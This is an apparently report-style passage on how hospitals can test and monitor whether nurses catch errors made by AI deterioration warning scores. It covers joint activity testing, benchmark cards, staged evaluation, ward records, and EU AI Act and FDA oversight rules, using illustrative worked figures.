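In Schultzberg's real example, a carefully measured score predicted clicks poorly. The data came from 183 experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline indicated what readers would get, and Schultzberg compared differences in the ratings with differences in clicks. The corrected R² was 0.023. To keep the risk at 10% when choosing a headline that might not attract more clicks, the ratings would have had to differ by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

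That failure isn't very surprising because, as Schultzberg points out, clarity and clicks are different things. A robustness benchmark for warning scores measures something much closer to the nurse's task, so it should predict better. Nobody has collected the comparisons that would show how much better.

The comparisons also have to be of the same kind. Suppose radiology models differ a lot in robustness and radiologists gain a lot from AI advice, while ward models differ little and nurses gain little. Pooling the two groups would make robustness look like an excellent predictor of those gains, even if it predicted nothing within either group. Schultzberg constructs a case in which R² is 0 in each of two groups and 0.81 when they are pooled. A hospital would therefore need evidence from similar users, patients and time limits, and researchers would have to define "similar" before looking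 at the results.

Within such a group, the comparisons should still cover many models, users and sites. Ten comparisons at one hospital might show only how its own nurses respond to one developer's models. Schultzberg's simulations give a rough idea of how many comparisons are needed. They assume a true R² of 0.6 and a rule that accepts a change on its benchmark score alone if the estimated risk of no real improvement is at most 5%. The true risk was above 5% in 20% of the simulations when the rule was based on 100 earlier comparisons, and in 6% when it was based on 400.

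Those simulations also assume that the next model will resemble the earlier ones and that the relationship is linear. Linearity is doubtful when people are using a tool. Van der Vegt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants worked from prepared lists of documents of known quality. Improvements in the middle of the quality range did not significantly increase how much participants found. If robustness works the same way, a gain from 70% to 85% on altered patients could matter a great deal to nurses, while a gain from 85% to 90% could hardly matter at all. Detecting this difference would require comparisons at both levels.

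## Evaluation before and after deployment

A single hospital can't collect hundreds of comparisons between models and may not have enough nurses for the crossed experiment. But it can run a small test before buying a warning score and keep records once nurses are using it. Few organisations seem to do this. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, found 13 reports that met its criteria, only two of which evaluated nurses and AI in live work.

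### Testing people and AI together

*Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) describes the same gap in defence. Many military systems depend on a person to fix the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check effectively whether people do so. They also often overlook that a person may reject a correct output. In effect, they assume a high q_w and a q_c close to 1 without measuring either.

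One obstacle is that tests of AI usually need many cases, while people can get through only a few. Joint activity testing, which Morey, Rayo and their colleagues at Ohio State have developed since 2020, gets more out of those few by choosing them deliberately. The nursing experiment with misleading predictions used this method. A hospital could adapt it to the warning score in four steps:

1. Run the model on past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows, and sort them by how well it did. If a patient deteriorated, a predicted risk of 85% would put them in the good group, 50% in the moderate group and 10% in the bad group.
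2. Pick patients from all three groups, and include both emergencies and non-emergencies in each.
3. Have nurses assess these patients within the time they would have on the ward, some with the score and some without it.
4. Report accuracy and time taken separately for each group.

The last step matters because bad predictions make up a much larger share of the test than of the ward's predictions. Suppose nurses who see the score are right about 95% of patients in the good group, 75% in the moderate group and 30% in the bad group. If the test groups are equal in size, the average is 67%, but that figure doesn't apply to any actual ward. If 85% of standard patients belong in the good group, 10% in the moderate group and 5% in the bad group, nurses would be right about 90% of them. If the shares for altered patients are 60%, 20% and 20%, nurses would be right about 78%. The hospital can calculate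 these two figures only if it keeps the results for each group.

The results for the good and bad groups correspond roughly to q_c and q_w. The moderate group covers middling scores, which the weighted-average formula can't classify as right or wrong.

Testers can also plot people's performance against the difficulty of the cases. In Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo call this a joint performance graph and use it to look for brittleness, a collapse in performance as conditions get harder. They hope to extrapolate from the results to situations that nobody tested. That is reasonable if the new situation is a harder version of the old ones, but much less safe for a manipulated heart trace that looks normal, because the graph may not measure that kind of difficulty.

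Most of the laboratory's projects have had 20 to 30 participants, according to Ohio State University. If 25 nurses each judged ten patients from the bad group, the hospital could estimate q_w to within about 8 percentage points, assuming, as before, a q_w of about 30% and a correlation of 0.1 between judgments by the same nurse. That precision is enough to distinguish a q_w of 20% from one of 45%, but not to detect a difference of a few points between two models. With ten patients from each group and two minutes per patient, each nurse would need an hour.

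The method's developers report in AI Frontiers that every test so far has revealed significant vulnerabilities, and that organisations have used the results to accept, reject or invest further in a technology. The developers have an interest in the method, and they give no figures on how well its results predicted performance after installation.

Their advice on using the results is sensible, though. They warn against relying on fixing each failure a test uncovers, because every test misses some failures and a fix can introduce others. They would rather help staff recognise and recover from errors. The laboratory's draft design principles begin with the idea that a machine should show people where it doesn't fit the situation. For example, a warning score might mark an oxygen reading as an hour old, or show that its training data included nobody from this specialty.

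### A card for the warning score

Before any nurse takes part, the hospital can write down how the benchmark differs from the ward. Raman and colleagues propose a form for this, the BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's designers fill in one column with facts about their test, and each organisation that wants to use the results notes whether those conditions hold in its own setting. The card below adapts Raman and colleagues' questions to the invented test of models A and B, with the last two rows added for this report.

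| Question | Robustness test of models A and B | Does this hold on the ward? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | Predicting deterioration from patient records | Partly. The score helps a nurse decide whether to call the team |
| Where did the cases come from? | Researchers chose past patients, half of them emergencies | No. Emergencies are rare |
| Is the information complete? | Yes, apart from the testers' alterations | No. Some readings arrive late or never |
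| Does the model answer once or repeatedly? | Once per patient | No. The score changes during the shift |
| Does the model's output count as the final decision? | Yes | No. The nurse decides |
| What outcome do the testers measure? | The share of patients the model gets right | No. Patients need help in time |
| Which alterations does the test cover? | Noisy readings and one unfamiliar specialty | Partly. The ward may also get new equipment |
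| How long does the user have? | No user takes part | No. The nurse has about two minutes |

Raman and colleagues filled in two sample cards, and neither includes a question about altered inputs or time limits. A form like this can expose only the assumptions its writers thought to ask about. Raman and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the cards improve organisations' choices.

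### From benchmark to trial

The card feeds into what Raman and colleagues call staged evaluation, in which an organisation starts with cheap evidence and moves on to expensive evidence. For the warning score, the stages would be:

- *Benchmark.* The hospital tests models A and B on recorded patients, which gives a.
- *Interaction data.* It runs both models on live data from its own ward without showing anyone the scores, which gives a under ward conditions.
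- *Behavioural study.* Nurses judge recorded patients with the scores, for instance in a joint activity test, which gives q_c and q_w.
- *Trial.* Some wards use the score and others don't, and the hospital compares what happens to patients.

The hospital moves on when an assumption holds, or when relaxing it reduces performance only slightly. It shouldn't stop after the second stage, because in the study of medical advice for the public, interaction data could have revealed only about half of the fall in accuracy.

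Raman and colleagues suggest using a statistical test of whether benchmark and real conversations differ to check assumptions about the interaction. They also argue that a few samples from the real setting are enough. These suggestions don't work well together, because the test is less likely to detect a difference when the hospital collects less data, which makes it easier for the benchmark to pass. The hospital should instead set a margin in advance, as in the crossed experiment, and collect enough data to rule out a loss larger than that margin.

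Testing models in stages can also eliminate the better one. Nurses may decide better with model A than with model B if A's errors are glaring and B's are plausible, but a hospital that dropped A after the benchmark would never find this out. The hospital should therefore keep at least two models until the behavioural study.

A hospital should also finish that study before it signs a contract, because it has fewer options if it discovers a low q_w after buying the score. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* lists checks that hospitals can make while choosing a product, including their own clinical scenarios, usability tests and trial installations.

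### What to record on the ward

Monitoring can catch errors that no test covered. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) lists joint activity monitoring as a companion to joint activity testing. Nursing frameworks propose more specific measures. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* recommends tracking near misses, overrides and signs of alert fatigue, and *NAIL-G* suggests measuring the share of AI recommendations that staff independently verify.

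| Record | What it can reveal | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's judgment before seeing the score | Unaided accuracy, and how often the score changes a decision for better or worse | Judging first takes time and may change how nurses use the score |
| Overrides | How often nurses depart from the score | Good and bad judgment can produce the same rate |
| Response time | Whether nurses had time to check | A fast response may only mean an easy patient |
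| The patient's outcome | Whether the score and the decision were right, and so q_c and q_w | Treatment changes outcomes, and some go unrecorded |
| Decisions on inserted cases with known answers | q_c and q_w directly | Nurses may recognise the cases |

Hospitals can't judge how well nurses use the scores by setting a target for overrides. Among 100 standard patients, the steady nurse overrides 14 scores and is right about 86 patients. A more discerning nurse, who accepts 95% of correct scores and overrides 95% of incorrect ones, also overrides about 14 scores but is right about 95 patients.

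Recording a nurse's judgment before the nurse sees the score helps to explain the errors. If the nurse had already judged the patient to be safe, a wrongly low score may have changed nothing. If the nurse had intended to call the team and then didn't, the score probably caused the error. Asking for this first judgment on every patient would take too long, but the hospital could ask for it on a random sample of one in twenty patients and skip it whenever it would delay help.

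### When the outcome is missing or altered

To calculate q_c and q_w from real patients, the hospital has to know which scores were wrong. It often can't tell from the patient's record, because a good decision can prevent the event that would have shown the decision was right.

Suppose the AI gives low scores to 100 patients who need the emergency team. The nurses call the team for 40 of them, so q_w for these patients is 40%. Treatment prevents any recorded deterioration in 30 of the 40. The records then show that 70 patients deteriorated after a low score and that the nurses called the team for only 10 of them. An evaluator who relied on the records would estimate q_w at 14%. The other 30 calls would look like rejections of correct advice, which would lower the estimate of q_c too.

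Unrecorded harm has the opposite effect. If 20 of the 60 patients the nurses missed deteriorate at home, the hospital may never find out. With no other bias, it would then count 40 catches and 40 misses, and estimate q_w at 50%. Both biases can occur at once, so the hospital can't assume that its estimate errs in a particular direction.

A partial remedy is to have clinicians who can't see the score assess a random sample of patients soon after the nurse's decision. The sample has to include patients whom both the nurse and the AI considered safe, because nobody else is looking for mistakes that the nurse and the AI share. This is expensive, and the clinicians will sometimes be wrong as well.

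Inserting cases with known answers avoids the problem. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. In a hospital, the nearest equivalent to these screeners would be staff who monitor patients remotely, like the nurses who reviewed alarms at Kaiser Permanente. The hospital could add past patients' records to their queue, with the wrong scores the model actually gave them. It would need to intercept any resulting call for help before it reached the emergency team. Ward staff see their patients in person, so they would need short drills instead.

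If 60 nurses each saw one inserted wrong score a week, the hospital could estimate q_w to within 5 points after about 11 weeks, under the same assumptions as before. Errors would still be too rare to make nurses more vigilant. The hospital could also randomly assign the cases to busy and quiet shifts to measure how a heavy caseload affects q_w, without waiting for comparable patients to arrive.

### What the rules ask for

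Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, human oversight of high-risk systems is meant to prevent or reduce risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that those requirements include accuracy and robustness. The people overseeing a system are therefore meant to deal with the errors it still makes when it is robust, which may well be the ones that look plausible.

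Neither Article 14 nor Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires anyone to measure how many of an AI system's errors people catch. Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the "context of use". A regulator could reasonably argue that this context includes a time limit, such as two minutes per patient, but the article sets no test. According to the European Commission, Article 15 requires developers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article doesn't require them to measure that accuracy with a person using the system. It also calls on the Commission to encourage new benchmarks and methods of measurement, which could eventually include tests of people and AI systems working together.

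Article 14 comes closest to regulating the final decision in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for border control and law enforcement where it would be disproportionate. Nobody has to test whether two people catch more errors than one.

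The Act also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Time pressure, for example, depends on how many patients the hospital assigns to each nurse. Awareness may not be enough either, since clinicians in the chest X-ray study followed incorrect advice from a system they knew to be unreliable.

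These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including many in border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, nurses at a 1,050-bed hospital in western Romania have had an AI warning score since September 2024. The score is certified as a medical device, and the study says it will probably count as high-risk, in which case the 2028 date would apply.

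If a system is already on the market when the duties start, they apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The European Union has also told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product rules protect people well enough to replace parts of the Act's requirements. The nurse's score could therefore remain outside Articles 14 and 15 for years. The Act does not cover air-defence systems, because it excludes AI used only for military purposes.

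The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to a joint test in its 2016 guidance on human factors. It recommends that manufacturers watch at least 15 people from each group of users perform critical tasks, in conditions realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use. On a ward, those conditions should include time pressure. But the guidance isn't binding, and such tests are mainly designed to find mistakes in operating a device, such as misreading a display. They may not count it as a mistake when a nurse correctly reads a wrong score and follows it.

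In 2021, the FDA joined the Canadian and British regulators in recommending a focus on how well the person and the AI perform together. In its 2022 guidance on decision-support software, the FDA warned that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. It used that point to help decide which software counts as a medical device, but did not use it to create a test with a time limit.

DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* describes it as emphasizing human factors and signs of safety problems. Under the guideline, researchers should report how much users agreed with the system, which could supply some of the data for q_c and q_w. But a reporting guideline can't require a hospital or developer to run a study.

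None of these provisions or guidelines requires testing final decisions under a realistic time limit, though other parts of the AI Act, such as its risk management rules, might lead a careful developer to do so.

### Cost, misleading advice and models that change

The developers of joint activity testing concede that it requires expertise and is slower and more expensive than automated tests of AI. They are working on software and a step-by-step guide to make it easier. Raman and colleagues respond to the same objection by arguing that most of the cost comes early and is limited. They also propose a public database of trials so that organisations don't have to retest assumptions others have already tested.

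A hospital can spare an hour from each of 25 nurses. Finding enough altered patients with reliable outcomes is harder, but hospitals could share that work by exchanging recorded cases. They should be more cautious about sharing results, because q_w at a hospital with experienced staff may be a poor guide to q_w elsewhere.

A second objection is that it is wrong to mislead nurses. Testing with recorded patients harms no one, and the hospital can use the model's real errors instead of inventing new ones. It should tell nurses beforehand that some scores may be wrong, even though the warning could make them more suspicious than usual and raise q_w. Afterwards, it should tell them which scores were wrong so that they don't apply false lessons on the ward. Deliberately showing a wrong score for a patient currently in care would be indefensible. But without a test, nurses will first encounter these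 errors when a patient's life may depend on the decision.

The most serious objection is that developers replace models faster than researchers can study them. The chatbots Bean and colleagues tested, for example, were already old when the study appeared. If every new model needs a new study, the evidence will always be out of date.

The best approach is to measure how people respond to different kinds of error rather than to one version of a model. For example, nurses might accept 90% of correct advice and catch 70% of obvious errors and 20% of plausible ones. The hospital can then run a new model without nurses on past patient records, sort its errors into the two kinds, and use these rates to predict the final decisions.

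| Per 100 altered patients | Obvious errors | Plausible errors | Errors the nurses catch | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 10 | 16 | 79 |
| Model B | 5 | 10 | 5.5 | 82 |
| Model B's successor | 1 | 9 | 2.5 | 83.5 |

Nurses catch 53% of model A's errors overall. If the hospital had applied that single rate to model B's successor, it would have predicted about 86 correct decisions, almost 3 too many.

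This works only if someone sorts the errors before seeing which ones the nurses caught, since otherwise "obvious" would just mean "caught". The rates can also change as nurses get used to a model that is rarely wrong, and a new model may make errors that fit neither kind. For example, an obvious error could look plausible if the new model adds a fluent written explanation to its warning score. The hospital should therefore repeat a short version of the test each time it replaces the model. Having ten nurses judge ten wrong scores each would give q_w only to within about 12 points, but that would be enough to detect a large drop.

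Simulated users would be even faster, because a language model could simulate nurses' decisions for thousands of patients as soon as a new score was released. But Bean and colleagues found that simulated users can be a poor guide to real ones. A hospital could use simulation to choose which cases to show its nurses. Before trusting a simulated q_w, the hospital would have to compare it with the q_w of real nurses working under the same time limit.
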